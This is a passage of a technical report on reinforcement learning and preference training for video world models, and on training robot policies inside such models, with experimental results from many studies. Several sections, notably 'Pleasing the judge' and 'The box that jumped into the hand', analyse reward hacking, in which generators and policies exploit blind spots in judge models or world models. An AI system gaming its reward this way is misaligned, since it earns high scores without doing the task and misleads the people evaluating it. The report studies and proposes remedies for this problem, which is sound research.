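Wu and colleagues' video model generates one token at a time and outputs a probability for each, so the probability of a video is the product of its token probabilities. A diffusion model such as Cosmos 3 generates video by removing noise in small steps and outputs no such probabilities. Calculating the probability of a particular video would require working out how these steps stretch and squeeze the space of possible videos around it, which takes far too much computation at this size.

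A common workaround, Flow-GRPO, adds fresh random noise at every step. Each step is then a draw from a bell curve, whose probability is easy to compute, and Flow-GRPO uses these step probabilities in place of the video's probability. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DiffusionNFT*, object that this restricts the choice of sampling method, among other drawbacks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldCompass*, found that when all candidates started from the same initial noise, the added noise changed the scenery but hardly changed the camera's movement. The candidates therefore all followed the command about equally well, and there was little to learn from comparing them.

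DiffusionNFT does without the probability. It treats each generated clip as if it were a recording, adds noise to it, and has the model predict the difference $v$ between noise and clip, as in pretraining. A score $r$ between 0 and 1, computed from the advantage, determines whether the model moves towards the clip or away from it. With the setting that *WorldCompass* uses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = r\,\|v_\theta - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|(2v_{\text{old}} - v_\theta) - v\|^2,$$

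where $v_\theta$ is the current model's prediction and $v_{\text{old}}$ that of the copy that generated the clips. For a single clip, the loss is lowest when

$$v_\theta = v_{\text{old}} + (2r-1)(v - v_{\text{old}}).$$

*WorldCompass* halves the advantage, limits it to between −1 and 1, and rescales it to get $r$. The four futures above would have $r$ values of 0.85, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.15. The loss for the best clip is lowest if the prediction moves 71% of the way towards it, for the worst if the prediction moves equally far in the opposite direction, and for the middle two if it doesn't change. The actual changes are much smaller, because the same weights have to work for every clip and noise level.

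This needs only the finished clips and their scores, not a record of the steps that produced them. *DiffusionNFT* (2025), the preprint of the same work, reports up to 25 times the efficiency of Flow-GRPO.

### Learning from pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces numerical rewards with pairs of videos in which a person or a judge model preferred one to the other. It has no step in which the model generates new videos and receives rewards, so it looks like ordinary supervised training, but it comes from the same problem. Suppose we want a model $\pi$ that earns a high reward $R$ without moving far from a reference model:

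$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[R(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best solution multiplies the reference probability of each video by $e^{R(x)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(x) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

If the probability that someone prefers one video to another depends on the difference between the videos' rewards, the constant cancels. Developers can then fit $\pi$ to the preferences without computing a reward.

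For diffusion models, prediction errors $E$ replace the probabilities, because a model predicts likely videos with less error. For a preferred video $w$ and a rejected video $l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = (E_\theta^{\,l} - E_\theta^{\,w}) - (E_{\text{ref}}^{\,l} - E_{\text{ref}}^{\,w}),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.20 on both videos and $\beta$ is 100. If training brings the errors to 0.19 on the preferred video and 0.21 on the rejected one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. Errors of 0.20 and 0.22 give the same loss, although the model has become no better at predicting the preferred video.

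*PhyWorld* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls DPO offline reinforcement learning because the preference pairs are fixed before training starts. If the model develops a new kind of mistake during training, no pair will correct it.

### Rewards measured against recordings

Wu and colleagues pretrained versions of the video model iVideoGPT on about 87,000 recordings of a Google robot handling objects on a table. The reward for reinforcement learning was the negative sum of two measures of how much each predicted frame differed from the recorded one: the pixel difference and LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people.

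A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning reduced the LPIPS distance of multi-step predictions by 9.2%, from 14.8 to 13.4, and the squared pixel error by 26%. Another 150,000 steps of ordinary training only reduced LPIPS to 14.5. Reinforcement learning also reduced the repetition rate from 48.6% to 9.9%. The drop in repetition explains only part of the gain, because resampling the original model until it produced a prediction without repetition still left LPIPS at 14.4.

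Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to small language models that predict how the state of a text game changes. The reward was 1 for a completely correct prediction and 0 otherwise. In the smallest model, accuracy rose from 39% to 74% when the player's action changed nothing, but only from 24% to 33% when it changed something. Even an exact reward can therefore improve accuracy mainly in the easy cases, which for a robot would be the moments when its arm touches nothing.

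A recording also shows only one possible outcome. Suppose a pushed box slides in 70% of cases and tips over in 30%, and the picture doesn't show which will happen. The reward is 1 if the generated outcome matches the recording and 0 otherwise. A model that generates both outcomes at their true rates gets an average reward of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while a model that always generates a slide gets 0.7. Reinforcement learning therefore favours a model that never shows the box tipping, even though tipping may be the outcome a safety engineer most needs to see. Ordinary diffusion training is designed to reproduce the true probabilities and doesn't have this bias.

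One of Wu and colleagues' results fits this account. A single prediction from the reinforced model was better than the best of five from the original, but the original model did better when they took the best of 100. This suggests that reinforcement learning had narrowed the range of futures the model predicted.

### Rewards without a recording

Recordings exist only for actions that somebody carried out. To train on other actions, developers need a different source of rewards.

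*WorldCompass* rewards a world model for generating video that follows camera commands. The base model, WorldPlay, moves a camera through a scene in response to eight commands, such as "forward" or "turn left", and combinations of them. A separate 3D vision model estimates how the camera moved in each generated clip, and the reward is the share of movements that match the command. A second reward comes from HPSv3, a model that scores how good the frames look and how well they fit the caption. The training data are 4,000 captioned images and random commands.

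To save computing time, the software generates the earlier part of a video once and then generates 16 versions of the next clip. Producing 16 versions of the sixteenth clip this way takes 31 clips (15 earlier clips plus the 16 versions), instead of the 256 needed to generate 16 full videos. This method also shows which clip went wrong. When training used a single score for the whole video instead, the model became worse at following commands.

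In videos of 381 frames, accuracy on combined commands rose from 19.7% to 54.8% for the larger version of WorldPlay (8 billion parameters) and from 19.6% to 42.9% for the smaller one. On single commands, the larger version improved from 64.3% to 76.6%. When *WorldCompass* replaced its DiffusionNFT-style training with a GRPO-type method, accuracy on combined commands hardly changed, at 20.0%. These results don't test contact, because the commands move a camera that doesn't touch anything.

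Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVXploreRL*, train a world model for robot arms using rewards based on both recordings and a learned judge. They start with Wan2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters, and first train it on robot recordings with actions. For 90% of the training examples, the reward measures how closely the prediction matches a recording, both in pixels and in the features of V-JEPA 2.

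For the other 10%, they alter the recorded actions by shifting them in time, making movements up to 15% larger or smaller, or adding a slow drift. No recording shows what these altered actions would have done, so a second world model, a version of V-JEPA 2 that takes actions as input, predicts the features of the outcome. The reward measures how closely the generated video matches that prediction. This extends training to actions outside the data, but the reward is only as reliable as the second model's predictions for those actions. A further reward for sharp and stable images applies to all examples.

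On recordings from AgiBot, a two-armed robot, reinforcement learning raised the similarity between predicted and real frames from 20.5 to 21.2 decibels, or about 14% less squared error. On DROID, the similarity rose from 20.8 to 21.7 decibels. Pairs of human evaluators compared predictions for 100 AgiBot recordings without knowing which model had made them. They preferred the physics of the model trained with reinforcement learning in 60.5% of judgements and that of the original model in 22.5%. On how well the predictions followed the robot's actions, they preferred the trained model in 65% of judgements and the original in 18.5%.

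In *ABot-PhysWorld*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used judge models to create preference pairs for DPO. They fine-tuned Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator, on robot recordings and had it generate several videos for each instruction. One vision-language model wrote a checklist for each task. For a task involving an apple, the checklist might include whether the gripper passes through the fruit, and whether the fruit is firmly held or just sticks to the gripper as if magnetized. A second model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the videos against the checklist, and the best and worst videos became a pair.

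In the test, another vision-language model used the generated videos to answer 886 questions about 174 robot scenes. DPO raised the share of correct answers from 87.9% to 93.1%, while the image-quality score stayed at 0.77. The world model generated these videos from written instructions. *ABot-PhysWorld* also describes an action-conditioned version, but does not report how much DPO helped it.

Zhao and colleagues collected preferences from about 350 people, who rated videos from eight generators. They used 1,000 pairs of these videos to train a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 that had already been fine-tuned to continue videos. A judge model then scored the results from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.99 for the original Wan2.2 to 3.09, with the largest gain in shadows and reflections (3.36 to 3.57). Solid objects improved only from 2.79 to 2.84 and liquids from 3.03 to 3.04, even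 though more than half of the training pairs showed collisions. The comparison also includes the effect of the earlier fine-tuning, so the effect of DPO alone is unknown. The model does not take robot actions as input, and Zhao and colleagues leave training policies inside it to future work.

### Pleasing the judge

Every judge model has blind spots, and reinforcement learning rewards any video that scores highly, even if it does so only because of a blind spot. The generator can then learn to score higher without predicting the world any better, which is usually called reward hacking. This resembles model exploitation, except that the world model is now the one being trained and the errors are in the judge. The same concern applies to judges trained specifically for physics, such as WorldPhy's reward model, which is discussed with the benchmarks below.

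In *WorldCompass*, training with image quality as the only reward raised the quality score, but the videos became almost motionless and accuracy on single commands fell from 64.3% to 35.9%. When command-following was the only reward, accuracy on combined commands rose to 36.4%, but image quality collapsed.

Before training, *PAVXploreRL* tested its reward for blind spots by scoring the real recording alongside eleven alternatives, including noisy, slowed-down and frozen versions. Without a correction, the reward never ranked the real recording first, because V-JEPA 2 was biased towards videos in which nothing moved. The correction subtracts points when a video resembles the prediction for a robot that stays still. With it, the real recording came first in 82% of cases, but in the other 18% training would still have favoured one of the alternatives.

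Judges also make obvious mistakes. Zhao and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro has described visibly moving liquid as completely still. Wu and colleagues tried using a vision-language model to decide whether a robot had opened or closed a drawer, but found it unreliable and used people instead. Newer judges may be better, but training would still push the generator toward outputs that they wrongly score highly.

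Many of the reported gains come from tests that closely resemble the training reward and would miss this problem.

| Study | Signal used in training | Main evidence of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Distance from recorded frames | The same and similar distances, on new recordings |
| *WorldCompass* | Estimated camera movement, image quality | The same two scores |
| *PAVXploreRL* | Recordings, V-JEPA 2, image quality | Similar scores, and blinded human comparisons |
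| *ABot-PhysWorld* | Checklist scored by Gemini 3 Pro | Questions answered by a different judge model |
| Zhao and colleagues | Human preferences | A judge trained on ratings from the same study |
| *GroundedDream* | Comparison with recorded rollouts | Simulator outcomes and trials on a real robot |

Even recorded outcomes don't entirely remove the problem. Wu and colleagues trained five versions of their model, each on a different measure of image similarity, and each version generally did best on the measure it was trained on. Zhao and colleagues also report scores for all 250 of their test prompts, although most of these prompts had supplied candidates for the training pairs.

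The usual response is to combine rewards with different weaknesses. In *WorldCompass*, using both rewards improved command-following more than either alone and maintained image quality. But neither reward penalises the way long videos gradually degrade. *WorldCompass* acknowledges this and limits the degradation by training more cautiously and for fewer steps. Zhao and colleagues restrict DPO to the highest noise levels to stop the model from gaining reward through the choice of noise level.

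Chen and colleagues use one model to write the questions and another to answer them. They also include questions with different correct answers, so that a judge can't do well by always reporting that nothing is wrong. This makes the judge more careful, but it can still miss the same errors as the judge used in the test. When *PAVXploreRL* ran the published ABot-PhysWorld model on its own robot scenes, the videos looked realistic but often showed the robot grasping the wrong object.

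The human comparisons in *PAVXploreRL* are better evidence, because the evaluators saw the real outcome next to both predictions and their judgments were not used in the reward. But they agreed with each other least about physics, and they only judged predictions for recorded actions. The altered actions have no real outcome to compare with unless someone runs them on a robot.

### Correcting whole rollouts

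*GroundedDream* starts from Cosmos 3 Edge and collects new recordings of a robot policy acting, including its failures. The world model then receives the start of a recording and the recorded actions, and generates four consecutive chunks of video, each continuing from the model's previous prediction. In simulation, the four chunks cover 3.2 seconds.

A second network, the critic, compares these rollouts with the recordings. It sees the V-JEPA 2 features of all four chunks together, along with the start, the instruction and the actions. Its training widens the gap

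$$\mathbb{E}[D(z,c)] - \mathbb{E}[D(\hat z,c)],$$

where $D$ is the critic's score, $z$ the features of a recording, $\hat z$ those of a generated rollout and $c$ everything they have in common. The world model's training narrows the gap. A limit on how sharply the score can change turns the gap into an estimate of the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the generated features would have to move to have the same distribution as the recorded ones.

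Strictly speaking, this correction is not reinforcement learning. A reward is a single number for each rollout, whereas the critic also gives a direction in which to change each chunk. The critic compares distributions instead of single outcomes, so it doesn't give a better score to a model that always shows the box sliding. It also keeps learning from recordings as the world model changes, which makes its errors harder to exploit for long than those of a fixed judge. But the critic can't correct anything that V-JEPA 2's features leave out.

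On simulated tasks with a bowl, the average error in the bowl's position fell from 9.0 to 5.5 pixels in images 256 pixels wide. The chance of ranking a successful action sequence above a failed one rose from 71% to 85%. Without the critic, the added policy recordings and training the model to continue from its own predictions raised ranking accuracy to 79%, more than half of the full gain, but reduced the position error only to 8.1 pixels. On longer tasks of nearly 26 seconds, the full method's ranking accuracy was only 67%, where 50% is chance.

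*GroundedDream* then froze the world model and trained policies inside it with GRPO, using a separate classifier to label each generated rollout as a success or failure. A policy could learn to exploit this classifier too, by producing rollouts that it wrongly labels as successes. The classifier was right on 94% of 500 simulator videos, but it labeled 24 of the 224 failures as successes. The final success rates therefore come from running the policies in the simulator or on the robot.

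In simulation, policies trained in the corrected model did better than those trained in the uncorrected one in all three training runs on each of two tasks, with average gains of 15 and 19 percentage points. Most of the improvement seems to come from the critic. In one set of runs, policies reached 74% and 76% on the two tasks without the critic, and 88% and 100% with it.

The real-robot test used a two-armed robot and four tasks: standing a bottle upright, putting a pen in a container, stacking cups and inserting a test tube into a rack. For each task, the world model learned from 80 recorded attempts. Each policy then had 50 trials per task.

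| Task | Before reinforcement learning | Trained in the uncorrected model | Trained in the corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 34% | 42% | 50% |
| Pen | 26% | 40% | 60% |
| Cups | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Test tube | 30% | 36% | 46% |
| Average | 31% | 39% | 51% |

The last two columns show 102 successes against 78, in 200 trials each, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016). This is the most direct evidence in these studies that correcting a world model helps a real robot, although the corrected policies still failed about half the time. The trials covered only five object placements per task, and the repeated training runs took place only in simulation.

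*GroundedDream* also tested unfamiliar placements in the simulator. In one task, moving the bowl outside the range of the world model's training data reduced a policy's success rate from 68% to zero. From 25 starting positions, the uncorrected model predicted 36% success and the corrected model predicted 4%. In a second task, the policy still succeeded in 68% of attempts after the move, while the uncorrected model predicted 88% and the corrected model 76%. The corrected model was closer in both tasks but still overestimated the policy's success.

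## Training robot policies inside a world model

In *GroundedDream*, robot policies improved through imagined training, which works in rounds. For a robot that has to put an apple in a bowl, one round goes as follows:

1. The training software picks a real image from a recording, for example one that shows the gripper above the table.
2. The policy takes the image and the instruction and outputs a short series of movements, called an action chunk.
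3. The world model takes the image and the chunk and generates the camera frames that would follow.
4. The last generated frames go back to the policy, which outputs the next chunk. This repeats until the rollout is long enough.
5. A reward model, usually a separate network, scores the generated frames for success or progress.
6. The training algorithm changes the policy to make high-scoring movements more likely.

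After many rounds, engineers run the policy on the real robot and count how often the apple ends up in the bowl. Until then, nothing compares the generated frames with reality, so the policy can learn from errors in the world model or the reward model.

### Why engineers avoid real trials

A real robot can only make one attempt at a time, and somebody has to watch it and reset the scene afterwards, which is too slow for most reinforcement learning. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) built a world model of a robot arm that pushes a T-shaped block. They trained one policy inside it for 48 million steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The real arm takes five steps per second, so the same training would have taken 111 days of continuous operation. The team's own method needed 4 million steps,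 which would still have taken about nine days on the real arm.

Half-trained policies can also be dangerous, which Hafner and colleagues give as a reason to train robots from fixed recordings.

### The Dreamer line

Most current versions of this loop descend from the Dreamer agents. *KAN-Dreamer* (2025) credits the first Dreamer, from 2019, with showing that an agent can learn both a policy and a value function entirely from predicted rollouts. A value function estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. It lets training use short rollouts even when the reward comes much later. In its simplest form, the return that the policy tries to raise is

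$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t}\, v_T,$$

where $r$ is the predicted reward at each step, $v_T$ the estimated value of the situation in which the rollout ends, and $\gamma$ a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a rollout ends after 50 steps with the apple in the gripper. There is no reward yet, but the value function estimates 0.8 for this situation. With $\gamma = 0.997$, as in Dreamer 4, the return is about 0.69, so training reinforces the grasp although the rollout never reached the bowl. The policy can then also exploit errors in the value function.

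Dreamer 4, from September 2025, is the latest version and is trained in three phases. First, the world model learns from video, only some of which needs to include recorded actions. Hafner and colleagues then add outputs for actions and rewards and train these on the recordings, which produces a policy that imitates the recorded players. Finally, the policy practises on rollouts generated by the world model, which stays fixed, while a penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the imitation policy. The world model generates each frame in four noise-removal passes and can run in real time on a single GPU.

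Amigo and colleagues carried this design over from Minecraft to the world models for two of their real robots.

### Experiments on real robots

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, trained a two-armed AgileX robot on three tasks: sorting coloured bricks from a moving conveyor belt, packing clothes into a backpack and zipping it up, and closing a cardboard box around a cup. They started from π0.5, a published vision-language-action model. Each action chunk covers about 1.7 seconds. The world model generates the views of three cameras for that time, and a value model estimates from each frame how far the task has progressed. The chunk's advantage is the average value of the $H$ generated frames minus the value at the start:

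$$A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} V(\hat o_{t+k}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value model rates the current image at 0.40. A chunk that picks up the brick might lead to frames rated 0.55 on average, for an advantage of 0.15, while one that drops it might lead to frames averaging 0.30, for an advantage of −0.10. Training sorts the advantages into ten bins and teaches the policy which movements go with each bin. To get good movements, the software then gives the policy the highest bin's label as an extra input.

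The value model first learned to estimate how much of a demonstration had passed. These estimates rose too smoothly to reflect small failures, so Yang and colleagues also trained it on failed attempts, with a final reward of −1 for failure and +1 for success. In separate brick-sorting experiments, the full method reached 70%, compared with 35% without this second kind of training.

The most informative comparison is with RECAP, which trains the policy on recorded attempts labelled with advantages. RISE begins with nearly the same procedure on the same recordings and then adds imagined training. The *RISE* preprint (2026) reports 20 trials per task for each method. RECAP succeeded in 50%, 40% and 60% of trials on the three tasks, and RISE in 85%, 85% and 95%. Another 50,000 training steps did not improve RECAP's success rate on brick sorting, which stayed between 30% and 50%.

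Most of the gain seems to come from new situations. When the policy tried new movements only from recorded images, the success rate for brick sorting rose from 35% to 40%. When it could also continue from generated images, the rate reached 70%. Yang and colleagues still had to collect about 3,000 to 3,700 real attempts per task, most of them human demonstrations. The world model also needed seven days of general training on 16 GPUs, then three days of training for the tasks on eight GPUs.

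*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on two single-arm robots, with 30 trials per task. On the Franka Panda, a precise research arm, the tasks were putting a banana on a plate, putting bread in a toaster and opening a drawer. Training in the world model raised the average success rate from 51% to 80%, and the banana task accounted for more than half of the additional successes. On the AgileX Piper, a less precise arm, the average rose only from 16% to 29%, and the robot still failed to fold a towel in 24 of 30 trials. Starting from the stronger π0.5 policy, the Piper improved from 34% to 57%. *WMPO*, which also trains in a world model but lacks WoVR's safeguards against prediction errors, reached 64% on the Franka and 19% on the Piper.

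*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. A G1 robot attempted two tasks, putting a tissue in a box and putting headphones on a stand, 20 times each. It succeeded in 27 of the 40 trials before training inside the world model and 32 afterwards, while a version of WoVR reached 29. Differences of three or five successes could easily be due to chance.

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) changed the data that the world model learns from. A vision-language model generated instructions from images of the table, such as "flip the block upside down", and π0.5 tried to carry them out for up to eight hours at a time without supervision. The odd wording often led to unexpected behaviour, including missed grasps, slips and collisions that human demonstrations rarely contain. Yin and colleagues trained a world model on 30 hours of this "play". They then used it to further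 train simple policies that had learned from five to ten demonstrations, starting from 10 to 20 recorded arrangements of the objects. On a real arm, with 20 trials per policy, this improved the success rate by up to 65%. A world model trained on human demonstrations gave smaller gains, and some policies trained in it got worse on the real robot.

The table adds up the trials of the studies that give success rates for every task.

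| Study | Robot | Starting policy | Main comparison | Trained in the study's world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RISE* | AgileX, two arms | 20 of 60 | RECAP: 30 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| *WoVR* | Franka Panda | 46 of 90 | *WMPO*: 58 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| *WoVR* | AgileX Piper | 14 of 90 | *WMPO*: 17 of 90 | 26 of 90 |
| *HaWMPO* | G1 | 27 of 40 | WoVR, partial version: 29 of 40 | 32 of 40 |

The RISE result and the WoVR result on the Franka are too large to be chance. They show that imagined training can help a real robot on tasks for which the world model has plenty of recordings. The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks, robots and amounts of data differ.

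### Experiments in a simulator

WoVR and HaWMPO also report results on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. In these experiments, the world model learns from recordings of the simulator, and the final test also takes place in the simulator. This test can show whether a policy has learned to exploit the world model, but it omits anything the simulator does not contain, such as worn grippers, changing light and control delays.

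Jiang and colleagues gave every method the same 2,500 simulator attempts per group of ten tasks. The starting policy had been trained on one demonstration per task and succeeded in 40.5% of attempts. Reinforcement learning directly in the simulator raised this to 44.6%, *WMPO* to 50.9% and WoVR to 69.5%. So when attempts were limited, using them to build a world model improved the policy more than training on them directly. On the longest tasks, *WMPO* did not improve on the starting 13.8%, while WoVR reached 35.8%. A starting policy trained on all the demonstrations had less room to improve, and WoVR raised its success rate from 88.1% to 96.0%.

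In HaWMPO's experiments on three of the four groups, the success rate rose from 48.7% to 63.7%, while WoVR without one of its main components reached 60.9%. This 2.8-point difference is small compared with how much WoVR's results vary between the two studies. On the tasks with different objects, Jiang and colleagues measured 76.2% without that component, while Chen and colleagues' reproduction reached 49.6% from almost the same starting rate. Chen and colleagues stopped all training after 200 steps, which may explain part of the gap.

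### The box that jumped into the hand

In their survey of robotic manipulation, Wang and colleagues call closed-loop exploitation the most stringent test of a world model's reliability, because the policy actively searches for predictions of high reward.

The task was for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. The world model had learned from 16.5 hours of unstructured recordings of the real robot. The policy started from scratch, without demonstrations, and a classifier rewarded it for generated frames that looked like the task being done.

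The policy learned to get a high reward without grasping the box. In one rollout, it moved the hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into the hand in the generated video. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it. Neither motion would have lifted the box on the real robot.

This looks like the apple mistake from the beginning of the report. If most recordings that show a hand in the lifting pose also show a box in it, a model trained on them will tend to predict a held box from the pose alone. An ordinary test on recorded movements might never reveal the error, because people who operate a robot rarely lift an empty hand next to a box. Reinforcement learning found the error because exploiting it earned more reward than actually trying to lift the box.

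Amigo and colleagues then ran the exploiting policy on the real robot. The box stayed where it was, and the cameras recorded the real outcome of the robot's movements. The team retrained the world model on the old and new recordings together, trained a new policy in it, and looked for the next exploit. They went through this cycle seven times, collecting 0.19 to 1.00 hours of data per round and 4.4 hours in total. Afterwards, the world model no longer showed the box teleporting or sliding by itself in those situations.

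The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that imitated demonstrations succeeded in 7, a difference too small to show an advantage over imitation. A PPO policy trained in the same patched world model succeeded only once. The real-robot comparison did not include a policy trained in the unpatched model, so it is unknown how much the seven rounds contributed.

Amigo and colleagues describe their method as a safe substitute for training on real robots because it avoids hardware damage and unsafe behaviour. The patching, however, requires the robot to run policies that engineers already know are wrong. The risk was small in this case because the policy could shift each joint's target by at most 0.02 radians per step, or about 11 degrees per second, and the exploits involved only an empty hand in the air. It would have been riskier to test an exploit in which the simulated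 hand passes harmlessly through a table edge.

### When exploitation does little harm

Yin and colleagues report that in several runs with their weaker world models, the policy partly collapsed into movements that made no sense in reality but earned a high predicted reward. More reassuringly, many of these policies still worked well on the real robot. Yin and colleagues suggest that such a policy learns both useful and useless behaviors, and that the useless ones hardly matter on a real robot because they apply to situations that only the world model produces.

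Yin and colleagues also found that, with longer training, some policies kept improving in the world model while their real success rate fell. Small errors in predicted depth or contact shift the line between success and failure, so a policy that practises near this line for long enough settles on movements that succeed only in the world model. The researchers therefore recommend testing on the real robot during training and stopping when the real results get worse. They don't report how many runs showed this decline and how many didn't.

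The two studies gave their policies very different amounts of freedom, which may explain why exploitation was harmless in one and ruinous in the other. Yin and colleagues froze a policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained only a small network to choose the random noise from which the policy generates a movement. Whatever this network learned, the robot's movements stayed roughly like those in the demonstrations. The humanoid's policy had no such restriction and could replace the grasp altogether. Neither study tests this explanation, but it is consistent with *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large.

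Keeping a policy close to human demonstrations also limits what new behaviors it can learn. A policy that exploits its world model and still succeeds at the task may have learned habits that its success rate doesn't reflect, such as pressing harder than necessary.

### Remedies during training

Prediction errors grow as a world model generates new frames from its own earlier ones, so many developers keep rollouts short. RISE generates at most two consecutive chunks from each recorded image, or about 3.3 seconds. None of its tasks can be finished in that time, so the method depends on the value model to score unfinished attempts. If the value model gives a half-closed zip the wrong score, the rollout is too short to correct the error.

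RISE also mixes recorded attempts into the training data, and its success depended heavily on the proportion. In one series of brick-sorting trials, success was 5% when recordings made up a tenth of the data, 50% when they made up six tenths and 30% when they made up nine tenths. The policy forgot what it had learned from real experience when there were too few recordings, and had little room to improve when there were too many.

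WoVR uses long rollouts but starts some of them from recorded frames shortly before the moment when the policy tends to fail. If the robot usually loses the banana after eight seconds, the world model can start just before then and avoid the errors it would make in generating the earlier frames. Jiang and colleagues choose one such moment for each task. On two groups of LIBERO tasks, removing these later starts lowered the average success rate from 82.5% to 79.7%.

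Restarting and short rollouts deal with errors that build up over time, but offer much less protection against an error that appears at once. The box still teleported in the humanoid's practice episodes, even though they began with real frames and lasted at most 6.4 seconds.

HaWMPO tries to recognise bad predictions and make them count for less. Chen and colleagues had their world model predict the outcomes of recorded movements and compared the generated frames with the real ones in depth, motion, image features and image quality. From these comparisons, a further network learned to give each generated chunk a hallucination score $H$ between 0 and 1 without seeing the real outcome. Training then uses the reduced reward

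$$\hat R = (1 - \alpha H)\,R,$$

where $R$ is the original reward and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the discount. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and a score of 0.5, a success counts for 0.85 instead of 1.

People labelled 50 generated chunks as hallucinated or sound. When each hallucinated chunk was paired with each sound one, the network gave the hallucinated chunk the higher score in 94% of pairs. A measure of image quality alone identified the hallucinated chunk in 31% of pairs, which is worse than guessing, so the hallucinated chunks often looked better than the sound ones.

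The discount helps less than this accuracy suggests. It raised the success rate by an average of 2.8 points across three groups of LIBERO tasks, but in one group it lowered the rate by 2.4 points until Chen and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 1. Part of the reason may be that HaWMPO trains with GRPO, which rescales the rewards in each group by their spread. Suppose seven of eight rollouts fail with a reward of 0 and the eighth succeeds only because the box teleports. The eighth rollout's advantage is 2.47 whether its reward is 1 or 0.7, because the spread shrinks along with the reward. The discount makes a difference only when the group contains other successes or when it cuts the reward to 0. Early in training on a hard task, successes are rare, so a false one may well be the only one in its group.

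A policy's movements also change as it learns, and they gradually drift outside the range the world model was trained on. WoVR therefore updates the world model as well as the policy. The world model first learns from 1,500 attempts by the starting policy. After the policy has trained inside the world model for a period, it makes another 1,000 attempts in the LIBERO simulator, which serves as the real environment, and the world model learns from these too. Shortly before this update, the success rate inside the world model was still climbing while the rate in the simulator lagged behind, so the first rate overestimated the policy. The update brought the two rates closer together.

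Jiang and colleagues checked whether the benefit came only from having more data. When all 2,500 attempts came from the starting policy, the average on two groups of tasks was 77.5%, compared with 82.5% when the improved policy contributed 1,000 of them. Increasing the starting policy's attempts from 1,500 to 2,500 added only 1.7 points. Recordings of the current policy therefore help much more than additional recordings of an earlier one.

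Amigo and colleagues' patching follows the same logic, but they look for errors deliberately. They train policies to exploit the world model and collect real data where they succeed. They also have people explore the world model through a virtual reality headset, controlling the simulated robot with their own movements, and record more real data wherever the predictions look wrong. These targeted recordings made up about a fifth of the humanoid's training data. PlayWorld collects broader data through unsupervised play, which covers many kinds of contact before any policy can exploit the gaps.

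Fresh real data is the best supported of these remedies. It produced the largest gain in WoVR's comparisons, and it can correct the false prediction, while the others only limit how much the policy learns from it. But collecting it gives up some of the safety of imagined training, because a robot has to carry out movements whose consequences the world model is known to get wrong. Speed limits, padded objects and an empty room therefore matter more in these rounds than in ordinary testing. Seven rounds of patching also remove only the exploits that appeared during seven rounds of training, and a different algorithm or a longer run could expose others.

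### What a higher success rate leaves unmeasured

All of these studies judge the finished policies mainly by how often they complete the task. RISE also awards partial points, for example 2.5 out of 10 for putting the cup in the box and 5 once the side flaps are folded. Amigo and colleagues measured how straight and smooth a four-legged robot's path was when it pushed a cube into a goal. The reported results do not include contact forces, near misses or damage.

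Training also leaves out force, because the reward models in these experiments score camera images. WoVR's tomato task asks the robot to put a tomato in a box and close the lid, and a squashed tomato in a closed box would meet that description. If squeezing harder prevents slips, imagined training will reward it. Jiang and colleagues also found that their trained policy moved the banana to the plate faster and more directly than before. This is an improvement when the path is clear, but if a hand is in the way, doubling the arm's speed quadruples the energy of the impact.

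A near miss has no effect on the reward either. An arm that passes a centimetre from a person's face and an arm that stays a metre away both get the full reward if the apple lands in the bowl. The world model defined at the start of this report has a separate output for safety cost, $c_t$, which could penalise such movements, but the training loops described here use only the reward. Adding a cost would not be enough by itself, because the policy could exploit errors in the predicted cost as it does with the predicted reward.

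How a robot fails matters as much as how often. After training inside the world model, the remaining failures in RISE included stuck zips and deformed cardboard tabs. A robot that fails in a tenth of its attempts by pulling until something tears has a higher success rate than one that drops an object in half of them, but it may be less safe.

Rare failures will usually not appear in the tests. Suppose a policy breaks something or hurts someone once in 200 attempts. There is a 90% chance that 20 trials would include no such failure, and engineers would need about 600 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They could run 600 trials quickly in the world model, but the recordings used to train it probably contain few or no such accidents, so it may well generate 600 attempts in which nothing goes wrong.

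## What theory says about errors in a world model

Six hundred generated attempts are informative only if the success rate in the world model is close to the real one. A model with tiny errors at each step can still be substantially wrong about the whole attempt.

### How small errors add up

When the same policy runs in reality and in a world model, each has a probability distribution over what happens next. If the two distributions differ by at most $e$ in total variation at every step, then the probability that a given event happens next, such as dropping the apple, also differs by at most $e$. The distributions also share at least $1-e$ of their probability. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses this overlap to bound the error over many steps.

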